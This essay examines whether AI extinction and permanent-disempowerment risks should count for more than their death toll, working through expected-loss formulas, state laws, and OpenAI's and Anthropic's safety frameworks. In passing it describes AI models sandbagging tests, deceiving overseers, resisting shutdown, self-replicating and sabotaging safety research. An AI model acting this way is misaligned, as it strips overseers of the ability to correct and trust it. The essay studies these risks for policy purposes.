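# Should extinction and permanent disempowerment count for more than their death toll when AI risks are ranked?

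## What does it mean to weigh an outcome beyond its death toll?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to more kinds of harm than developers, regulators and researchers can examine at once, so they usually sort the dangers into risk domains. A risk domain is a class of AI-related danger that people assess as a unit, such as loss of control, biological weapons or chemical weapons. Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for makers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, have to consider four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single domain; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses six domains and splits loss of control into a sudden and a gradual kind.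 The grouping affects any comparison, because an assessor who starts from the European domains must separate chemical weapons from the other weapons before judging whether they deserve less attention than loss of control.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, sorted scenarios from the literature into three degrees. A "deviation" does too little economic damage to meet the threshold that United States security agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction.

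In a bounded mass-casualty domain, direct harm can be very large but its reach is limited, so humanity as a whole recovers. Chemical and radiological weapons are the standard candidates.

### Expected deaths

Ranking risks across domains requires a common measure. Safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and applies it to AI. One way to combine probability and severity is to calculate expected deaths, which means multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the number of people it would kill and adding up the results.

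A death toll is a crude measure of severity, and there are broader ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports ratings by 272 experts, who judged severity on a five-step scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic" that included physical, economic, social and institutional harm. But the scale doesn't distinguish between outcomes in its top step, so one that only just qualifies as catastrophic and one a thousand times worse both get a 5. A death count can keep rising until it reaches the size of the world's population.

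The chance that a single exchange with an AI system causes harm is usually tiny, but the chance that at least one exchange causes harm during a year can be much higher. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the choice between these two probabilities can move the same danger from low risk to high. Comparisons between domains therefore have to use the same period, and a year is convenient.

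### Catastrophes with and without recovery

A global catastrophe is a disaster that seriously damages human well-being across the world. Chin sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, while Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, or about 800 million people. They also reserve the word "catastrophic" for disasters that allow eventual recovery, whereas Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Chin's usage is more convenient because it leaves recovery as a separate question.

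An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He contrasted this with "endurable" global disasters, from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes three ways humanity's long-term potential could be destroyed: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives but can never leave some terrible condition.

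In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares candidate definitions of the term and finds "extinction" inadequate for several reasons. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the concern must be premature extinction. Even the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if intelligent and sentient successors take its place. Extinction also leaves out cases that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war that reduces the survivors to subsistence and permanently ends advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

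Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently wipes out much of humanity's expected value, which is the average value of its possible futures, each weighted by its probability. She measures the share lost against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly, and she suggests a threshold of 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. She prefers expected value to "potential" because of cases like a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. Her definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, but if potential means the best future still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, since that future could still happen.

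*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) treats existential catastrophe as several possible endpoints. It classifies futures by whether humans survive, whether they can sustain or rebuild a civilisation, and whether they have meaningful influence over where it goes. In this scheme, processes involving AI can lead to any of four outcomes, all of which are existential except recoverable catastrophe.

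| Outcome | What humanity loses for good | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable catastrophe | Nothing it needs for a viable future | Possibly billions |
| Irreversible collapse | The capacity to restore civilisation | Any number short of everyone |
| Permanent disempowerment | Meaningful influence over its future | Possibly none |
| Extinction | Everything | Everyone |

The existential endpoints can overlap and need not occur in any particular order. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses meaningful influence over its future and cannot regain it. Handing decisions to machines does not count as permanent disempowerment as long as people keep realistic ways of taking those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki reject mortality as a measure of existential severity because a healthy and numerous population could be permanently powerless, while the survivors of a disaster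 that killed billions might rebuild.

### Two domains that tie

Suppose that loss of control has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that a chemical attack has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 8,000. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 800 expected deaths a year for each.

These figures are hypothetical, chosen so that the two domains tie, and are not forecasts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly, and some experts find the scenarios implausible. The example also includes only one outcome for each domain. A fuller model of loss of control would add outcomes for the milder degrees that Stix and colleagues describe, each with its own probability and death toll.

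Two risks can have the same expected death toll but play out very differently. At the stipulated rates, chemical attacks would happen about once a decade and kill roughly 80,000 people in a century. Loss of control would have a 99.999% chance of killing no one in the same period. Anyone who ranks risks by expected deaths alone must rank these two equally.

The case for breaking the tie is the lost-future argument: an existential catastrophe is far worse than its death toll because it also removes all the value the future would have held. To let that consideration in, the formula needs one more term:

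**loss = p × (D + F)**

Here p is the yearly probability of the outcome and D is the number of deaths. F is the future loss, the value of the future that the outcome destroys, measured in deaths. If F is 72 billion, losing the future is as bad as 72 billion deaths. We set F to zero for the chemical attack because humanity recovers. F is close to what Greaves's baseline of painless extinction measures, except that her baseline also includes the remaining years of people now alive, which the formula already counts under D.

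The existential weight, w, expresses the same judgement as a ratio. It is the number of times worse than its death toll an existential outcome is taken to be:

**w = (D + F) / D**

When F is zero, w is 1 and the domains tie. When F is 72 billion, w is 10 and loss of control has ten times the yearly loss of the chemical attack, which stays at 800.

| Weight (w) | Future loss (F) | Yearly loss from loss of control | Probability at which the domains would tie |
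|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 800 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 8 billion | 1,600 | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 | 72 billion | 8,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 792 billion | 80,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The last column matters most in an argument. An assessor who accepts a weight of 10 but thinks loss of control is ten times less likely than stipulated ends up with a tie again. So two people can agree entirely about the value of the future and still rank the domains differently because they disagree about probability. They can also reach the same ranking while disagreeing about both the weight and the probability.

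### Why the future loss has to be added

Dropping F and telling assessors to multiply the deaths in existential domains by ten would be simpler. This gives the right answer for extinction but not for permanent disempowerment.

Suppose instead that in the 1 in 10 million outcome, AI systems permanently take over every consequential decision and nobody dies. D is then zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so a multiplier would rank this outcome below a single fatal car accident. The weight is also undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero.

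Adding F avoids the problem. If permanent disempowerment destroyed as much future value as extinction does at a weight of 10, its yearly loss would be 7,200, nine times that of the chemical attack. If it destroyed only a tenth as much, its yearly loss would be 720, and the chemical attack would rank higher. How much it destroys is a moral question that can't be settled by arithmetic, but the formula can include the answer. The weight is still a useful shorthand for outcomes in which everyone dies.

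One dispute over definitions matters little for ranking, because the same arithmetic applies on either side. Greaves would call a takeover with a 1% chance of escape an existential catastrophe from the day it happened. Sienicki and Sienicki count an endpoint as reached only if the loss really is permanent, and they warn that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish that. Under either definition, the assessor multiplies the future loss by 99%, which reduces it from 7,200 to 7,128.

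### How bad, how likely, and how much assessment would help

The sum D + F describes how bad an outcome would be, and p describes how likely it is. People often confuse the two and take "existential" to mean that a risk is probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates them by describing loss of control as "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

Neither quantity settles what an assessor should work on next. In an example from Greaves, someone helps a stranger across the road, and through a chain of accidents that changes who gets born, this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. On one of the definitions she considers, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. But it would make no sense to devote enormous resources to preventing it, because nobody could have foreseen the connection, and refusing to help was just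 as likely to end in disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more practical point that priority also depends on the quality of the evidence, competing risks and opportunity costs, however large the loss.

The value of an assessor's time depends on how much the work would reduce the loss. Suppose that a year of testing AI models for help with chemical weapons would lead to safeguards that cut the chance of an attack by a tenth, preventing 80 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that a year of testing for loss of control would cut its probability by only one part in a thousand, because the tests are immature and developers do not know what to do with the results. At a weight of 10, this work removes 8 units of loss out of 8,000. The chemical work should come first, even though loss of control is the larger risk by a factor of ten. If the loss-of-control tests were as effective as the chemical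 ones, they would remove 800 units and should come first instead. At this weight, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when testing for loss of control cuts its probability by one part in a hundred, a tenth of the proportional reduction from chemical testing.

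## How do AI developers and lawmakers rank these domains now?

Most of the largest AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company will test its models for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written their own definitions of the gravest AI risks. Neither group explicitly gives extra weight to extinction or permanent disempowerment. California and New York set a threshold of harm and treat all outcomes above it alike. OpenAI does much the same. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ranks dangers roughly by expected damage, and its ranking depends on what it counts as damage.

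### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user, and the same threshold applies to each.

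New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for human harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries and for financial harm at $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

In the stipulated example, the chemical attack kills 8,000 people, which is 160 times California's threshold, and the loss-of-control outcome kills 8 billion, which is 160 million times the threshold. The law treats both alike, which makes sense for its purpose, because legislators used the threshold to set which risks a developer has to plan for and left developers free to choose what to work on first. Permanent disempowerment fits the definition less easily, because a permanent AI takeover that hurt nobody would cross the threshold only if it caused enough property damage.

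In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, giving existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. It deals with statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents. Its definition sets a much higher threshold than 50 casualties, although an existential threat is only one example of what can meet it.

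The EU's Code of Practice lists four domains but doesn't rank them. A developer's duties are triggered by risks in the legal category "systemic". Effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse can contribute to a risk being systemic, and so can the speed at which harm arrives. A developer can therefore cite irreversibility as a reason to take a risk seriously, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight it should carry.

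Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress in September 2026. In November, *Reason* magazine reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI altogether. It has not become law. Someone could support the same ban either because they put a very large weight on losing the future or because they think loss of control is likely enough to justify it on expected deaths alone.

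### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 beta version defined "catastrophic risk" similarly but explicitly included existential risk, a clause the 2025 version drops. Extinction qualifies under either definition because it kills far more than thousands. But a permanent takeover without deaths, which the 2023 version covered as an existential risk, would now count only if it caused enough economic damage.

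Crossing the threshold isn't enough to put a capability on OpenAI's main list, the Tracked Categories, which it measures whenever it releases a model that its framework covers. The risk has to meet five criteria:

- OpenAI can identify a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe in the sense just given.
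- The harm is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

In April 2025, three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (an AI system's ability to speed up AI research).

Only the last criterion mentions permanence, and a risk can meet it by being either sudden or irreversible. A chemical attack qualifies because people die at once, and a slow loss of control qualifies because nobody could undo it. The criterion gives no extra weight to either suddenness or permanence.

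The second criterion, measurability, has had more effect on the list. In 2025, OpenAI split one of its tracked categories, Model Autonomy, into three. Self-improvement stayed on the main list because OpenAI considered a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities plausible, new and potentially irremediable. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation moved to a second list, the Research Categories, because OpenAI considered their threat models too immature for the same scrutiny. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is its ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, which comes close to a description of loss of control.

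The Research Categories also include sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than it would in use, and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers. OpenAI gives two general reasons for keeping a capability on this list. Either researchers can't yet measure it rigorously, or it causes no direct harm but could weaken the protections against the tracked risks. So measurability explains only some of the placements.

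These categories still affect what the company does. Under the framework, if a model has long-range autonomy and dangerous capabilities in a tracked category, the company plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It plans to move autonomous replication to the main list. Until then, autonomous replication gets less routine measurement than cyberattacks because of the state of the tests, regardless of the size of the loss. Measurability affects how much a year of testing can achieve, but not the probability p or the loss D + F in the formula.

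OpenAI also sets two levels of danger within each tracked category, "High" and "Critical", which reflect its priorities. At the Critical level, a model could help an expert create a novel biological threat that kills millions, or speed up AI research so much that people might lose control of the system. In either case, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the High level, it requires security controls and safeguards against misuse for biological and chemical capabilities, but only security controls for self-improvement. It explains that High self-improvement is an early milestone, by which it should have made progress on the protections it will need later.

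Google DeepMind also organises its Frontier Safety Framework around capability levels. The third version, from September 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment. DeepMind has described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and OpenAI has a similar reason for keeping several autonomy risks off its main list.

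### Anthropic's ranking by expected damage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses four threat models, or ways AI could cause a catastrophe: sabotage by AI models inside organisations that depend on them, automated research and development, weapons made from known chemical or biological agents, and weapons made from novel ones. Anthropic explains in an appendix that it would rather study a few risks closely than many superficially, and gives its criteria for choosing them.

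Anthropic's main criterion is high potential damage combined with high likelihood. A footnote connects this to expected damages, which the company calculates like expected deaths but for harm of any kind. It sometimes makes rough estimates and sometimes reasons informally about which threats would score highest. It does not choose a unit for measuring harm. It mentions loss of life, social disruption and economic damage for biological attacks, and lasting shifts in power for automated research.

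Three other considerations can change the order. Anthropic gives higher priority to risks that AI clearly helps create, beyond what other technologies and background conditions contribute. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. And it gives some priority to threats that are hard to spot early, or where addressing them would prepare the company for other threats.

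Taken literally, the historical comparison counts against extinction, which has never happened to humanity, so the case for loss of control has to rest on the exception. The point about early warning strengthens that case, since people can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond. But Anthropic makes the same point about biological attacks, so this criterion does little to distinguish existential domains from bounded ones.

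Requiring a clear role for AI can break the tie in the stipulated example without any existential weight. Suppose the yearly chance of a chemical attack would be 9 in 100 without AI and is 10 in 100 with it. AI then accounts for one percentage point, or 80 of the 800 expected deaths. Loss of control of an AI system can't happen without AI, so all 800 of its expected deaths count. An assessor using this method would rank loss of control first by a factor of ten, even with a future loss of zero.

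### Why biological weapons come before chemical ones

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated that it ran no internal evaluations of chemical risks, "in favor of prioritizing biological risks". The safeguards it activated for Opus 4 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But in a later account of its work on biological risk, Anthropic wrote that it had made biological weapons a major initial focus because of their potential consequences.

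In the February report, Anthropic explains more fully why it considers chemical weapons a lower risk than biological ones. Pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history. Chemical weapons have at times been extremely damaging, but an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks for the total harm to be catastrophic, and each would give the authorities a chance to intervene. Anthropic also thinks AI could remove important obstacles to a biological attack by supplying knowledge and skill.

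Anthropic puts biological weapons first because it expects an attack to do more damage and AI to make more difference. OpenAI similarly cites the higher potential severity of biological threats. Neither company's reasoning relies on the lost-future argument.

Both companies say they also guard against chemical misuse, so the main effect of the lower rank is that the chemical domain lacks its own measurements. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and uses their results as indicators for the combined category. In Anthropic's February report, the evidence on known chemical and biological weapons comes from a trial of bioweapons planning, discussions with biosecurity experts, two sets of virology tests and a set of laboratory biology questions. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology could look safer on these tests than it was.

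Both companies' frameworks rank radiological and nuclear weapons lower still, because the companies are ranking the part of the danger that their models could change. By severity alone, nuclear weapons would rank well above chemical ones. Anthropic set radiological and nuclear weapons aside because an attacker's main obstacle is access to materials, so better knowledge speeds up the work less than it does for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was still working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. OpenAI moved both kinds to its Research Categories, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and that a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment. It gives nuclear risks priority over radiological ones because they are likely to be much more severe.

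### Pandemics in dollars and in deaths

Anthropic's February report uses COVID-19 as its benchmark for biological damage, citing estimates including 7 to 13 million excess deaths, $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, and another $10 to $17 trillion in future productivity and earnings lost to disrupted schooling. The August edition, as quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that a 1% yearly chance of an equally damaging event could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars.

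Lost output and schooling come to between $24 trillion and $31 trillion. At a 1% chance a year, that is an expected loss of about $240 billion to $310 billion a year, not counting the deaths. The expected death toll is 70,000 to 130,000 a year, roughly 90 to 160 times the 800 for each domain in the stipulated example. At those odds, a biological domain would easily outrank the chemical one even with no extra weight for existential risk.

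Anthropic considers novel pathogens separately and says they could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, but it considers it implausible that even a novel pathogen alone would cause human extinction. thezvi, who disputes much else in the August report, agrees that direct extinction is unlikely and that a chemical attack would be a much smaller threat than a pandemic.

Anthropic also estimates the probability of this threat in three steps. It gives each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and each resulting weapon a 5% to 20% chance per decade of getting out, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. With ten such actors, the range would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade,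 which matches the lowest and highest overall figures that thezvi reports.

If ten times the damage of COVID-19 also means ten times the deaths, or 70 to 130 million, the expected toll is between 350 and 260,000 deaths a year. At the bottom of that range, novel pathogens would rank below both domains in the stipulated example, and at the top their expected toll would be hundreds of times higher. The probability range alone spans a factor of 400, more than the largest existential weight considered so far. Even for an assessor who cares a great deal about the future, a disagreement over one of the three steps could therefore decide the order.

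thezvi thinks the estimates are too low, especially the chance of release, and asks how many threat actors and attempts they cover. He also objects that Anthropic treats the first step as unlikely while accepting that secret weapons programmes probably exist. That objection has some force, but a programme that makes known agents need not be trying to design something worse than any natural pandemic. The criticism of the final step is harder to answer, because accidental releases depend on routine laboratory failures more than on anyone's intentions.

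### Automated research and sabotage

Anthropic comes closest to giving existential outcomes extra weight when it discusses automated research. In February it wrote that the value at stake there "could be a multiple" of that in any of its other threat models. It is concerned that AI systems could soon do most or all of the work of advancing fields such as robotics, cyberwarfare and AI itself. A country that pulled ahead could gain lasting power over the others. If the systems developed dangerous goals, the harm could be unbounded, "up to and including humanity losing control over civilization entirely".

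Anthropic describes its main worry here as "major, enduring changes in the global balance of power", which a death toll doesn't measure. But this category is wider than existential catastrophe, since one state could dominate its rivals for decades and eventually fall. Anthropic doesn't say how much extra weight it gives such changes, and it reports no internal consensus on how likely they are.

Anthropic judges the importance of sabotage by how much it raises the probability of a later catastrophe. An AI model that altered the results of safety research, or hid vulnerabilities in code for a later model to exploit, might not kill anyone directly. For example, Anthropic says that if sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm of sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe.

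The same reasoning applies to the stipulated example. If sabotage raised the yearly chance of losing control from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million, it would add 400 expected deaths. At an existential weight of 10, those deaths would count as 4,000 units of loss, and sabotage would outrank the chemical attack. Any extra weight on the final catastrophe also applies to the events that make it more likely, which is one reason the choice of weight affects a large part of a developer's safety work.

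Anthropic's February ratings of current risk come in a very different order from the stakes:

| Threat model | Potential damage, in Anthropic's view | Risk in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Could be a multiple of any other | Very low |
| Sabotage | Nearly as big as automated research | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Could far exceed COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
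| Known chemical or biological weapons | Catastrophic, with biological worse than chemical | Very low but not negligible |

Automated research has the largest stakes, but Anthropic gave it the lowest rating because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from being able to automate research fully. Such a rating describes the danger from existing models, so it can change with the next release. A company would start with novel weapons if it assigned its researchers by current ratings, but with automated research if it prepared for the largest possible loss.

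The safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry match the stakes more closely. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, developers should make a strong case that individuals and small teams can't use a model to cause a catastrophe with known weapons. For novel weapons, the case has to hold against well-funded groups, which would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For automated research, it has to hold against teams backed by leading states and against the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. Developers would also need to show that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic can't unilaterally commit to meeting all of these standards, but they show which dangers it thinks deserve the strictest protection.

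### What changed by August 2026

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The report groups the dangers into three threat models, puts known and novel weapons under one heading, and replaces "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings". In February, Anthropic described sabotage as raising the risk of "future catastrophic outcomes". The August wording is "future significantly harmful outcomes", as quoted in *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The new wording seems to set a lower bar, although the rest of the analysis still concerns catastrophic harm.

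Anthropic also defines misalignment risk formally, as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after its safeguards. It splits this total according to whether the misalignment is already known and how widely it appears in a model's behaviour. For each part, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs by the expected harm if it does and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The expected harm could include future losses. But Anthropic rates the factors in words such as "low" and "very low", so readers can't work out how much worse it considers a permanent loss of control than a pandemic. thezvi accepts that the breakdown is true by definition but doubts that it is a useful way to think about the problem, since nobody knows how to measure the parts.

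Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. Its rating for automated research is now low as well, with less confidence than before. Anthropic describes the most acute version of this threat as compounding AI-driven research that increases effective scale, a measure combining computing power and algorithmic efficiency, by a thousandfold to ten-billionfold in a single year. It treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning.

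Anthropic changed its definition of a dangerous novel weapon between the two reports. In February, its threshold concerned weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it revised the threshold on 26 May to follow the threat more closely. The July policy lowers the required damage to consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. It also changes the required capability, so that a model now has to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whose scarce expertise is the main barrier to such weapons. thezvi worries that this neglects other ways AI could help. The new threshold could therefore be easier or harder to reach, depending on the model.

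OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, but Anthropic still leaves them out of its core threat models. thezvi finds the omission odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. The two companies could make different choices even if they agreed about the likely damage, because a cyberattack that cost $300 billion would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but might fall well short of destabilising global systems.

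### How each rule treats the same outcomes

The hypothetical example lets readers compare a threshold with a ranking by expected damage. The table adds the variant with permanent disempowerment and no deaths. For the last row, the future loss is 72 billion for both extinction and permanent disempowerment.

| Rule | Chemical attack that kills 8,000 | Loss of control that kills everyone | Permanent disempowerment without deaths |
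|---|---|---|---|
| California's casualty and damage threshold | Above | Above | Above only if property damage exceeds $1 billion |
| OpenAI's severe harm | Above | Above | Above only if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Expected damage, counting deaths alone | 800 a year | 800 a year | 0 |
| Expected damage, counting the lost future | 800 a year | 8,000 a year | 7,200 a year |

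The two thresholds can't rank the outcomes that exceed them, and raising them would help only by excluding the chemical attack. If OpenAI required a million deaths, it would exclude the attack, but also any other disaster that killed 900,000 people, however likely. Once a risk is plausible, its probability also doesn't affect whether it meets a threshold. If chemical attacks became ten times rarer, both entries in the first column would stay the same, while the expected toll would fall from 800 to 80.

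A ranking by expected damage accounts for scale and probability, but someone has to decide what counts as damage. Anthropic's language on automated research places the company somewhere between the last two rows. Anthropic counts enduring changes in power as damage, so a takeover that killed no one would score well above zero, but it has not published a value for the future that such a takeover would destroy. Without that value, readers can't tell whether Anthropic would rank the takeover above or below a pandemic it considered a thousand times more likely.

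## Why would losing everyone be much worse than losing almost everyone?

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

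His reason is how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. If only 1% of people survived, everyone who lived later would descend from them, so losing that last 1% would matter far more than their share of the population.

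Death tolls alone support the majority view. With 8 billion people alive, the first step adds 7.92 billion deaths and the second adds 80 million. But the second step also includes the future loss, F, so it becomes greater once F exceeds 7.84 billion, which corresponds to an existential weight, w, of just under 2. Someone can therefore agree with Parfit about which step is greater while treating extinction as only about twice as bad as its death toll, but his claim that the second step is "very much greater" requires a much larger F. These figures assume that the survivors of the 99% war would recover fully. If they might not, part of F belongs to the first step.

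### What the lost-future argument assumes

The lost-future argument is that future people matter, that there could be very many of them, that their lives would be good on balance, and that an existential catastrophe would prevent all of those lives.

Almost everyone agrees that a company does something wrong if it buries waste that will poison people in 200 years, even though none of the victims is alive yet. Those victims will exist and suffer, whereas extinction prevents future people from existing at all. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that the world loses something good when a happy person doesn't come into existence. This claim follows from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. Defenders of a person-affecting view reject the claim on the grounds that never being born harms nobody.

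The claim that future lives would be good is easy to overlook. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler points out that the destruction of the Earth would end all joy, love and friendship, but also all torture, oppression and pain. He thinks it isn't obvious whether the good outweighs the bad, and he doubts that many people would even try to add it up. If future lives would be bad enough on balance to make F equal to −4 billion, the formula would give a weight of 0.5, and extinction would be only half as bad as its death toll. The philosopher Handfield expects that impartial reasons will eventually count against prolonging the species, although he thinks people's attachments would still give them reasons to carry on.

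Extinction would almost certainly prevent all later human lives. The journalist Jonathan Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, notes that no extinct species is known to have evolved a second time. Under permanent disempowerment, people would go on having children, so defenders of the argument have to claim instead that later lives would be far fewer or far worse. On the total view, a large and happy population with no say over its future might have lost very little.

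### Putting a number on the future

In a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article on nuclear war, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many people would never be born if humanity went extinct. He assumed that the population would stay constant, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would otherwise last ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. That gave him about 500 trillion future people, which implies a constant population of roughly 5 billion. He concluded that extinction put a million times more at stake than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

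*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes a later, conservative estimate by Bostrom of "at least 10^16 human lives of normal duration". He assumed that the Earth could support a billion people for Parfit's billion years. His less conservative estimates, which include settlement of space and minds running on computers, are vastly larger.

Ord estimates how long humanity could last from how long it has already survived. According to The New York Review of Books's review of *The Precipice*, humans have lasted about 3,000 centuries, which suggests that the chance of natural extinction is no more than 1 in 10,000 per century. If people faced only natural risks, they could expect about another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species and a tenth of Sagan's figure. But Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six,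 nearly all of it from human activity. Ord gives the million years as a length of time, which a constant population of 8 billion would turn into 80 trillion lives.

The table applies all three figures to the stipulated example, in which loss of control has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing everyone and a chemical attack causes 800 expected deaths a year. It assumes that lives last 100 years and counts each life that extinction prevents as one death.

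| Basis | Length of the future | People alive at a time | Future lives | Weight (w) | Probability at which the domains would tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's natural risk | 1 million years | 8 billion | 80 trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Sagan | 10 million years | 5 billion | 500 trillion | 62,500 | 1 in 625 billion |
| Bostrom's conservative figure | 1 billion years | 1 billion | 10,000 trillion | 1.25 million | 1 in 12.5 trillion |

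On Sagan's figure, the expected loss from loss of control is about 50 million lives a year, against 800 for the chemical attack. The two would be equal only if the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 625 billion. No test of an AI model could distinguish that from 1 in a billion, so an assessor who accepts the weight has in effect settled the ranking before looking at the evidence. The weight also overwhelms differences in how much assessment would help. A year of chemical testing that prevented 80 expected deaths would achieve no more than a year of loss-of-control testing that reduced the chance of extinction by two-millionths of its current value.

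Counting a future life that is prevented as one death is a moral choice, and many people who think future lives have some value would count it as much less. If each of Sagan's 500 trillion people counts as a thousandth of a death, the weight is about 63. It falls to 2 only if each counts as about 1/62,500 of a death. Even slight concern for possible people can therefore add a lot of weight, though an assessor who has no such concern would drop this part of the weight entirely. Doubts about the size of the future also reduce it. If a one-in-six risk continued in every century, the expected future would be only about six centuries long.

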